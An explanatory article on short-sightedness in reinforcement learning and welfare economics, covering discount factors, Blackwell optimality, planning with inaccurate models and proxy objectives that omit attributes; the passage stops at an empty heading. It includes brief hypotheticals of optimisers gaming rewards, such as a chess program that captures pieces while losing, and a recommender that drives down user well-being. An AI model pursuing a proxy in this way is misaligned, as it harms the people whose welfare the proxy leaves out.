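# Short-sighted behaviour of optimisers with narrow objectives in sequential decision-making

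## Sequential decisions, rewards and welfare

In a sequential decision problem, each action affects both the immediate reward and the situations the decision-maker faces later. Examples include a doctor adjusting a patient's dose every month, a government deciding each year how much to spend on flood defences, and a website choosing which article to show a returning reader. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies how a program can learn to make such choices well by trial and error. Welfare economics studies how choices affect people's well-being.

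A system can be very good at accumulating the reward its designers specified and still leave people worse off. It may look too few steps ahead, its objective may omit something that matters, or it may judge each choice separately when the value of that choice depends on other choices. People call all three faults "short-sighted", but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

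### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The model is very general. An action can be the voltage on a robot's motor or the decision to go to graduate school, and a step need not last any fixed time.

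*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the model as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function P gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still affects them. If a reader's trust depends on last month's headlines, a state that records only today's date is not Markov.

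A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Economists usually use the word for a rule that a government or central bank sets, such as a tax schedule, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Calling such a rule a "public policy" reduces the risk of confusion.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

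G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first is weighted at about 35 per cent of its value. With γ = 0, only the first reward, R₁, counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which roughly measures the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences noticeably affect the choice. This horizon is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. Rawat gives the closest economic equivalent of the discounted sum as the present discounted value of a stream of payoffs.

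The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

### A reading service and its user

For example, a service might show one user one article a day and receive a reward for each click. The user is either trusting or wary, and the service can detect which.

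| User today | Action | Clicks today | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Serve a good article | 2 | Trusting |
| Trusting | Push clickbait | 3 | Wary |
| Wary | Push clickbait | 1 | Wary |
| Wary | Repair trust | 0 | Trusting |

Pushing always wins more clicks today than serving does, 3 rather than 2 if the user is trusting and 1 rather than 0 if not. A service that maximises only today's clicks therefore pushes every day. Starting with a trusting user, it collects 3 clicks on the first day and 1 on each of the next nine, for a total of 12. Serving every day collects 20, and alternating between pushing and repairing trust collects 15. The highest possible total is 21, from serving for nine days and pushing on the tenth, because the count includes no later days on which that push could reduce clicks.

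The Bellman equation gives the same comparison with no last day, here using a discount factor of 0.9. Always pushing makes a wary user worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10 discounted clicks and a trusting user worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Serving trusting users and repairing the trust of wary ones makes a trusting user worth 2/(1−0.9) = 20 and a wary user worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. The totals of 12 and 20 match the earlier ones because a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a planning horizon of ten days. At a low enough discount factor, the ranking of the two policies reverses.

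A high discount factor does not guarantee foresight, because the choice of model can also shorten the horizon. Some researchers treat recommendation as a "contextual bandit", a problem in which the user's situation informs the choice but the choice does not affect the next situation. For the reading service, this removes the link between today's action and tomorrow's mood. In the resulting model, pushing is the best action in both moods, however close γ is to 1. Rawat stresses that the modeller chooses the bandit framing and that no fact about the world requires it.

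*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) models the same tension with more realistic dynamics. Its recommender chooses between "Chocolate" items, which attract more immediate engagement but lower the user's satisfaction, and "Kale" items, which are less appealing but raise it. Satisfaction is a number between 0 and 1 that the recommender cannot observe. Each recommendation shifts it slightly, and a satisfied user engages more with any given item than a dissatisfied one. The team computed the long-run value of each choice and found that Kale was better below a certain level of satisfaction and Chocolate was better above it. An engagement maximiser that plans ahead therefore raises satisfaction first, then gives up some of it for immediate engagement.

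The gap in long-run value between the two items was also small. Once the researchers added noise to the satisfaction signal, a standard learning algorithm could hardly tell the items apart except at the highest satisfaction levels. They built the model as an illustration, so its results are not measurements of real users. Still, it shows how much easier the learning problem is for the reading service, which can observe the user's mood and where the harm from clickbait appears the next morning instead of spreading over thousands of recommendations.

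### Reward and welfare

The table doesn't show whether the articles benefit the reader. Reward is the number the system accumulates. Welfare is how well things go for everyone affected, now and later, whether or not the reward measures it. Clicks are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that only partly captures welfare.

Reinforcement learning starts from what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They warn that the signal must indicate what its designers actually want. They give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find ways to capture them even if it loses the game.

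Utility is the economic counterpart of reward, but Rawat cautions that the match is inexact. Utility represents a person's preferences, which an analyst has to infer from the person's choices, whereas a reward function is a formula that somebody wrote down. The designers of the reading service therefore know exactly what its reward is, and can be mistaken only about whether it tracks anything worth having.

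Suppose each good article is worth +1 to the reader and each piece of clickbait −1. Ten days of serving then yield 10 units of welfare and ten days of pushing yield −10, so the policy with more clicks is also better for the reader. Now suppose that the articles that keep this reader's trust also spread false rumours about a neighbour. The click totals are still 20 and 12, so the service still ranks serving above pushing. It ranks policies only by clicks, and any benefit to the reader or harm to the neighbour is a by-product.

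### Horizon, scope and bracketing

A car owner who skips an oil change to save money this month, and pays for a new engine next year, has used too short a planning horizon. Most real cases also involve other faults, so a cleaner example is the robot that Sutton and Barto use for teaching. It collects empty drink cans in an office and receives a reward of 1 for each can. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when its battery is low it can also go back to recharge, which earns no reward. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

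Suppose searching brings in 2 cans a step on average and waiting brings in half a can. Suppose also that a search runs a high battery down to low half the time, and a low battery down to flat half the time. With a low battery, a myopic robot compares expected immediate rewards of −0.5 for searching, 0.5 for waiting and 0 for recharging. It therefore waits, and since waiting never restores the charge, it waits for ever at half a can per step. A robot that searches when high and recharges when low averages about 1.3 cans per step. With γ = 0.9 the robot chooses to recharge, because from a low battery recharging is worth about 12.4 and waiting for ever is worth 5. The myopic robot's loss is due only to its short horizon, since cans are all that anyone wants here and nobody else is harmed.

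An objective's scope is the set of outcomes and people it counts. Scope can be too narrow even when a decision has no long-term effects. For example, a route planner might send a van down a narrow street once, saving the firm two minutes but delaying forty residents by a minute each. The effects end within the hour, and no other decision depends on them. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 would pick the same street, because none of the rewards it adds up include the residents' delay.

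Narrow bracketing is a fault in how the decision-maker groups choices. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) contrasts broad bracketing, in which a person assesses the consequences of many choices together, with narrow bracketing, in which a person makes each choice in isolation. For example, a couple bracket narrowly when they buy the best sofa in one shop and the best table in another, and then find that the two do not fit in the room.

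Suppose a village council votes on a pump and a pipe at one meeting. Each costs 3, and neither delivers any water without the other, but together they deliver water worth 10. If the council judges the proposals separately, each loses 3 and it rejects both, even though the pair would gain 4. Judging them separately is the only fault here, since all the costs and benefits fall on the villagers within the year and the council counts them all. People make comparable mistakes with money. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which 28 per cent of participants chose a pair of gambles that was plainly worse than another pair on offer.

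Read and colleagues conclude from their review of the evidence that broad bracketing usually gives better results and that people often fail to do it even when they could. They also argue that narrower brackets sometimes lead to better decisions, so narrow bracketing, unlike an omission from the objective, is a fault that depends partly on degree and circumstance.

Broad bracketing is different from foresight, although a person who weighs a year of choices together is usually also looking a year ahead. In the village example, the pump assessed alone delivers no water, even over a century. Counting more people does not help either, because every villager is already in the sum. Similarly, adding the office staff to the can-collecting robot's objective does not make it recharge, and assessing the van's journey together with the rest of the day's deliveries does not bring the residents into the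 calculation.

### One word for several faults

Everyday speech blurs these distinctions, and so does some of the academic literature. *The myopia of learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993), a study of how organisations learn, uses "myopia" for three tendencies: ignoring the long run, ignoring the larger picture and overlooking failures. Ignoring the long run is a matter of horizon. Ignoring the larger picture is largely a matter of scope. In the paper's example of innovation, a firm that experiments bears the cost while its rivals share the results, so a single firm often does best by copying, but if every firm copies, nothing new appears. Even a firm that plans decades ahead could find copying attractive, because the loss falls mostly on others. Overlooking failures is a separate problem, a bias in the evidence from which the organisation learns.

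Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use "myopia" more strictly, but not uniformly. An entry by Dakara and abramdemski on the forum LessWrong defines the extreme form of myopia as considering only immediate rewards. It also describes a perfectly myopic AI system as one that optimises only for the current query or task, without trying to influence what comes after. A system that plans a thousand steps ahead within one task and ignores everything beyond it is myopic only by the second definition.

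*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes separating horizon from scope through a layer of checks above an AI system's optimiser. Before the system acts, these checks settle over what period consequences count, for whom they count (the "relational boundary"), and which losses nobody can safely undo. Social media ranking is the paper's main example of failure on the first two. Platforms that maximise engagement count clicks and session length over minutes. They leave out users' mental health over years (a failure of horizon) and people who never use the platform but live with the misinformation it spreads (a failure of boundary). Extending the horizon fixes only the first failure, because the system "can still sacrifice others". Chang also rejects merging the checks into one score, because a long-run gain could then offset harm to people outside the boundary.

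Chang gives no formulas for these checks and does not test them empirically. The supporting cases, which range from chatbots to Odysseus and the Sirens, only illustrate the scheme. The distinction between horizon and boundary still holds, because one clear case, such as the van, is enough to establish it. Chang also suggests that horizon, boundary and irreversibility form the minimal basis for governing an optimiser. This claim is less well supported, because the village council satisfies all three and still goes without water.

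*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) makes a similar distinction between horizon and scope. Among the reasons why objectives for advanced AI systems are hard to specify, it lists delayed feedback and distributed stakeholders separately. A user's satisfaction today may not reflect what the user learns or loses over time, and even a full account of the user's preferences may miss third parties.

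It can be unclear whether a harm comes from a short horizon or a narrow objective. Chang describes a patient who relieves back pain with tablets while the underlying injury gets worse, and attributes the mistake both to a short horizon and to a boundary that excludes the patient's future self. The right explanation depends on whether the patient's objective includes next year's pain. If it does, but discounts that pain steeply, a higher γ can change the decision. If the objective covers only the present self, raising γ cannot make next year's pain count.

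## Short planning horizons: when looking only a little ahead fails, and when it does not

A myopic reading service, with a discount factor of 0, pushes clickbait every day, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 serves good articles. The best policy changes at some discount factor between these two, and the example is simple enough that we can calculate exactly where.

### The threshold for the reading service

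Serving a trusting user every day earns 2 clicks a day for ever, which is worth 2/(1−γ). Pushing every day earns 3 clicks on the first day and 1 on every later day, which is worth 3 + γ/(1−γ). Serving is better when

2/(1−γ) > 3 + γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ turns this into 2 > 3 − 2γ, so serving wins exactly when γ is above 1/2.

Alternating between pushing and repairing earns 3 clicks every other day, worth 3/(1−γ²). Since 1−γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ), serving beats alternating when 2(1+γ) > 3, which again means γ > 1/2.

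The two thresholds agree because a push has the same effect on total clicks in either mood. It adds one click today and loses two tomorrow, since tomorrow's mood depends only on today's action and a trusting user gives two more clicks than a wary one whatever the service does. A push is therefore worthwhile only if 1 > 2γ. At γ = 1/2 the gain and the loss cancel, and every policy yields exactly 4 discounted clicks.

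| γ | Planning horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Serve every day | Push every day | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 20 | 12 | 15.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 200 | 102 | 150.8 |

The planning horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9 the first ten days carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99 the first hundred days carry about 63 per cent. The discount factors differ much more in how they treat a given delay. A reward ten days after the first keeps 90 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99, but only 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.5.

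A two-day horizon is enough here only because the harm from clickbait appears the next morning. If the user's mood instead reflected what the service did thirty days earlier, a push would gain one click today and lose two thirty days later, so serving would be better only if γ³⁰ > 1/2. That requires γ above about 0.977, a horizon of about 44 days. With a delay of a year, the threshold rises to about 0.998 and the horizon to about 527 days. A discount factor of 0.9 is ample in the original problem but would produce clickbait every day with either delay. The same arithmetic applies when a government discounts future costs at a yearly rate. If a training episode ends before the harm appears, the training objective leaves it out entirely.

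### The limit of patience

Often nobody has a good reason to prefer one discount factor to another. One way to avoid the choice is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. Serving averages 2 clicks a day, alternating averages 1.5, and pushing averages 1. However, rewards in any finite period do not affect this average. A service that pushed for its first thousand days, then repaired trust and served for ever, would also average 2, although it would collect 1,000 fewer clicks than one that served from the start.

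Blackwell optimality, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962, is a stricter standard. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Any such policy also has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average, like the one with a thousand days of clickbait, may not be Blackwell-optimal.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Raising the discount factor γ further does not change which policies are optimal. In the reading service the Blackwell discount factor is 1/2, so a service with γ = 0.6 behaves the same way as one with γ = 0.9999.

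Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a point. The reading service has two moods and two actions in each, which makes four policies. For any one policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations whose solution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference in value between two policies is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. For serving and pushing, it is (2γ−1)/(1−γ). Unless such a ratio is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there must be a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies change order. Above that value, the ranking of the policies stays the same.

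Raising the discount factor γ, which lengthens the planning horizon, can make a decision worse until γ passes the last value at which the best action changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a problem in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later. Another gives nothing immediately, 6 on the next step and −8 on the step after that, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². The second action is better only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. A myopic agent rejects this action because it gives too little weight to the 6, and a patient agent because it gives enough weight to the −8. At γ = 0.4, the second action has a value of 2.4 − 1.28 = 1.12, so the agent chooses it over the first, even though its undiscounted total is −2 rather than 1. The paper also proves that, even with only two actions, the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises.

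The example also has a third action, whose value matches the first action's value of 1 only at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. The first action is therefore optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4. An agent planning with γ = 3/4 could pick the third action, which is worse at every higher γ.

The Blackwell discount factor is always below 1 in a finite problem, but it can be extremely close to 1. Long delays raise it, as the thirty-day version of the reading service shows, and so do small lasting gains that require a large initial sacrifice. If a redesign loses 1,000 clicks today and then brings one extra click every day, it increases the discounted total only when γ/(1−γ) > 1,000, or γ is above about 0.999.

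The theorem shows that a high enough factor exists, but there is still no practical way to choose it for a real problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. For the reading service, where the true value is 1/2, their formula guarantees only that the factor is below roughly 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a horizon of about 670 million days. They expect that tighter limits are possible, and *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) and *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) continue this work for two-player games.

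### Planning with an inaccurate model

So far we have assumed that the service knows exactly how users respond. A real system usually has to estimate this from data, and the further ahead it looks, the more its decisions depend on those estimates.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors that most discussions treat as one in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation factor, γ_eval, is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The planning factor, γ, is a setting of the algorithm. The agent estimates a model of the environment and finds the best policy in that model using γ. It then follows that policy in the real environment, where its value is calculated with γ_eval. The planning loss is the largest gap, across all states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's policy.

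They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss is no greater than

R_max(γ_eval − γ) / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R_max/(1−γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/p) / (2n)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Π_γ is the set of policies that could be optimal at γ under some transition function, with the rewards held fixed.

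The term before the plus sign is the bias from planning with the wrong discount factor. It falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The rest of the formula is the risk of overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

The size of Π_γ explains the overfitting. At γ = 0 the set contains a single policy, provided no two actions tie, because the best immediate reward does not depend on what happens next. As γ rises, the set grows until it includes almost every possible policy, so errors in the model have more ways to affect the choice. Suppose clickbait had no effect on trust, but two of the three users who had been shown it happened to become wary afterwards. A far-sighted service would conclude that clickbait makes users wary and give up a click every day to prevent this, while a myopic service would ignore the coincidence.

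To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. The agent estimated a model from between 5 and 50 sequences of random behaviour, each ten steps long. The planning loss was high for very short and very long horizons and lowest in between. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 sequences its average stayed below about 0.65, which implies a horizon of less than three steps, compared with a hundred for γ_eval.

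The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but too little computing time to explore it fully. On the RockSample benchmark, the team varied how many possible futures a search algorithm sampled and how deep it searched. An intermediate depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replicated the result on random problems. They also calculated that, for these problems, the mathematical bound favours γ = 0 with fewer than about 50,000 samples of each action in each state, and the full evaluation factor with more than about 900,000. In the experiments, intermediate values did best with far less data than that, so the bound predicts the shape of the trade-off but is a poor guide to choosing γ.

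Their other finding weakens the case for short horizons specifically. They left the discount factor alone and made the agent plan as if some of its future actions would be random. The resulting curve was almost a mirror image of the earlier one, with moderate randomness giving the lowest loss. Restricting how closely the policy can fit the model's errors protects the agent, and a low discount factor is only one way to do this. It has the particular drawback of removing real delayed harms from the calculation along with the errors.

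The low planning factors in these experiments may also reflect the kind of problem. Each action in a random problem leads, more or less at random, to one of five states out of ten, so the advantage of a good position soon fades and planning further ahead gains little. By contrast, a three-step horizon would miss the only consequence that matters in the reading service with a thirty-day delay.

The argument also does not support a permanently short horizon. Jiang and colleagues show that an agent can choose γ by testing on held-out data, and that this does nearly as well as the best fixed value at each sample size. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. Because errors accumulate along a planned path, the agent should begin with a short horizon and lengthen it as experience from earlier tasks improves its model.

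Recent work finds the trade-off in larger learned models too. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns to simulate a robot's movements, then uses the simulation to plan. At each step it simulates many sequences of actions, performs the first action of the most promising one, observes the result and plans again. The paper's horizon test used the same trained model throughout and changed only how many steps ahead the planner simulated.

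| Simulated task | Score at the usual 6 steps | Best horizon and score | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Reaching for a target | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Performance on three of the four tasks was 9 to 86 per cent worse at 20 steps than at 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The paper attributes the decline to compounding prediction errors. On the finger task, where performance fell most, the model's error was 16 times as large after 20 steps as after 3.

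Some of the decline may come from a less thorough search at longer horizons. The planner considered the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, and a fixed number covers a smaller share of the possible plans as they get longer. The test covered only one planner and four tasks, so the range of 6 to 14 steps describes this system and not learned models in general.

### Judging actions by random play

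Some problems need little search even though their rewards arrive late. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 benchmark problems from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and a set of grid puzzles. They worked out every state and transition in each problem, then calculated each action's value if the agent acted at random from the next step onwards. In 104 of the problems, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal.

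The value of an action under random play includes every reward up to the end of the episode, without discounting, so this is not one-step myopia. The simplification is that the calculation assumes the agent will act randomly after that action.

The reading service has the same property. Suppose γ = 0.9 and, from tomorrow, the service tosses a coin each day to choose between its two actions. A trusting user is then worth 16 discounted clicks and a wary one 14. Serving a trusting user today is worth 2 + 0.9 × 16 = 16.4, and pushing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6. The service therefore chooses to serve, because a trusting user provides more clicks than a wary one even when later actions are random.

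The shortcut fails when a good first step leads to a good result only if skilful steps follow it. For example, a narrow bridge may be the best route for a careful walker but the worst for someone who steps at random. The problems where the shortcut fails also seem to be hard in practice. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 problems where the shortcut works, but in only 15 of the 51 where it fails.

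Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a measure they call the effective horizon, based on a simple search procedure. The agent tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions available at each step, the effective horizon is the lowest value of k + log_A m for which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

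The effective horizon measures how much searching a problem requires, whereas the planning horizon concerns how far ahead rewards count. The two differ in one of the paper's examples, where every correct action earns a reward but the agent receives the whole sum only at the last step. The effective horizon remains short even in a long episode, because random continuations run to the end and so include whatever the agent has earned. An agent with a short planning horizon, however, would give that final reward almost no weight.

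The figure of 104 in 155 depends on the choice of problems. All of them are deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and most are video games. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the best action could be identified from random play in a setting like recommendation, where chance matters and harm can build up over thousands of steps.

### When a short horizon is harmless

A short horizon does no harm if today's action does not affect later situations. A shop that decides each morning whether to put umbrellas in its window needs to consider only that day's sales, since the display does not change tomorrow's weather.

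Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the cost of a short horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate their result and refine it. One of the features is action variation, δ, which measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It is 0 if the choice makes no difference and 2 if two actions lead to entirely different states. Another is value variation, κ, the largest difference in value between any two states, calculated with the short-sighted discount factor γ. If γ′ is a discount factor high enough that more patience would change nothing, the loss from planning with γ is at most

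(δ/2) × κ × (γ′ − γ) / [(1−γ′)(1 − γ′(1 − δ/2))]

When δ is zero, the loss is zero even for a completely myopic agent. In the reading service, δ has its maximum value, 2, because the action alone decides the user's mood the next day. If a push lowered the chance of a trusting user tomorrow by only five percentage points, the service would gain a whole click today and lose a tenth of a click tomorrow, so a myopic service would be right to push.

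Small effects at each step can still do harm, because they can last and accumulate, as in the Chocolate and Kale model. The formula accounts for this. When δ is very small, the denominator is close to (1−γ′)², so at γ′ = 0.99 the upper limit on the loss is nearly 10,000 times δκ/2. If an agent ought to look a hundred steps ahead, action variation must therefore be tiny for the formula to guarantee that the loss is small.

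Lefebvre and Durand conclude that designers can treat recommendation as a contextual bandit when current recommendations do not affect the outcomes of later ones. Whether they do depends on the users. They also find that shorter horizons may be especially useful when the agent cannot observe the full state. This is a reason for caution about long-range predictions, but it does not make the unobserved consequences any smaller.

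Looking only a few steps ahead is also harmless if the agent has a good estimate of the value of the situation it will reach. The planner in HaM-World usually simulates at most six steps, then adds a learned prediction of all the discounted reward still to come, so later rewards still affect its choice.

With a good estimate of each mood's long-term value, the reading service needs to look only one day ahead. At γ = 0.9 a trusting user is worth 20 clicks and a wary one 18, so serving is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 and pushing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2. The estimates don't have to be accurate. The true difference between the two moods is 2 clicks, but the service will choose correctly as long as it estimates the difference at more than about 1.1. If it values both moods equally, a service that looks one day ahead will go back to pushing clickbait.

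The estimate also has to come from experience long enough to include the delayed harm. If users became wary thirty days after seeing clickbait and the service learned only from week-long records, its estimates would omit that harm, and so would any plan covering less than thirty days.

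## Objectives that leave things out

Planning further ahead helps the reading service count its clicks correctly, but it does not help the neighbour harmed by false rumours, because clicks do not measure that harm.

An objective may leave out an outcome because it is hard to measure, because nobody thought of it, or because somebody preferred to ignore it. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a shirt company that switches to the cheapest textile factory, where working conditions are dangerous. Leaving out those conditions was careless if the company did not know about them and deliberate if it did. The optimisation problem is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it alone who is to blame.

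Optimising an incomplete objective can still leave people better off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model for working out when it does not.

### A model with missing attributes

The model describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. People's welfare, U(s), is continuous and increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with each attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a lower bound, bᵢ.

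The designer gives the optimiser a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each of them. The optimiser then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model has no discount factor, and time measures only how far optimisation has gone.

By Theorem 1, if this process converges to a state s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in s*. Suppose instead that some unmentioned attribute k is above its bound. Lowering k slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and reduces C, which frees some resources. Because C is continuous, the optimiser can use those resources to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so s* was not the maximum.

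The theorem does not show that the final state is bad. If the unmentioned attributes matter little compared with what the resources can achieve elsewhere, reducing them may be right.

### Early gains and later losses

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Welfare is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Each has a lower bound of zero, because the square of a negative number falls as the number rises, which would violate the model's assumptions.

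Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers optimise only A + B. Suppose the platform starts with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7).

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The table assumes that A and B rise together while C and D fall together. Other routes are possible, but they all end in the last row.

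At the start, each extra unit of the proxy raises welfare by about 0.86 units. At (7, 7, 1, 1), each extra unit lowers it by 6. A platform that surveyed its users while the proxy rose from 2 to 10 would find welfare rising too, and could reasonably conclude that the proxy was sound. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show when welfare peaks, and welfare does not fall below its starting level until the proxy has made almost 99 per cent of its total gain.

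The reversal comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the welfare gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. Here the sensitivity of attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ). It starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources from the second pair to the first raises welfare. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10, and moving resources in the same direction beyond that point lowers welfare.

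### How much harm a proxy can do

The lower bounds of zero limit the damage to the platform's users. Theorem 2 covers cases where unmentioned attributes can fall much further. It applies when, for every welfare level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. This means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable.

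By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if optimisation can push welfare arbitrarily low. More exactly, for every welfare level u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the lower bound of k is below B, optimisation eventually brings welfare to u or less.

The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states with welfare of at least u has the highest proxy value among them. If k can fall further from that state, the optimiser can lower k and raise a measured attribute, which gives a higher proxy value than any state with welfare of at least u. Maximising the proxy therefore leads to a state with welfare below u.

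In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Welfare is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, maximising happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so welfare is about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would rise only to about 4.32, and welfare would fall to about −95.7.

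Neth objects that compactness is a poor test of whether a proxy does harm. With a lower bound of 0, welfare falls from 6 to 4.25 in a world that starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 in one that starts at (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether people end up worse off than they started. The condition also excludes every welfare function that has a minimum, even though a proxy can still do harm under such a function. If welfare can never fall below some number, then all the states with C(s) ≤ 0 have at least that much welfare, and those states extend downwards without limit.

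Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest possible welfare keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and its fall to that minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other attributes. Maximising the proxy must then result in lower welfare than at the start. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers of slightly less significance might improve its research overall, but no number of papers would make up for their significance falling to the minimum.

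Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so it does not require exact welfare values. It is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The platform fails the condition at (1, 1, 7, 7), where welfare is 16, because a state with no community well-being, (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), has a higher welfare of 17.3. The proxy still does harm from there because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero together. Actual Balance does hold from (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), where welfare is 18.8.

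The comparison with the best outcome also matters when better measurement requires a sacrifice. On the platform, maximising the proxy yields 5.9 units less welfare than the best state and 1.9 less than the starting state. By Neth's reasoning, finding and maximising true welfare would be worth a sacrifice of up to 5.9 units. All these results describe the end state of optimisation and leave out how quickly the optimiser reaches it.

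### Paying for measured work

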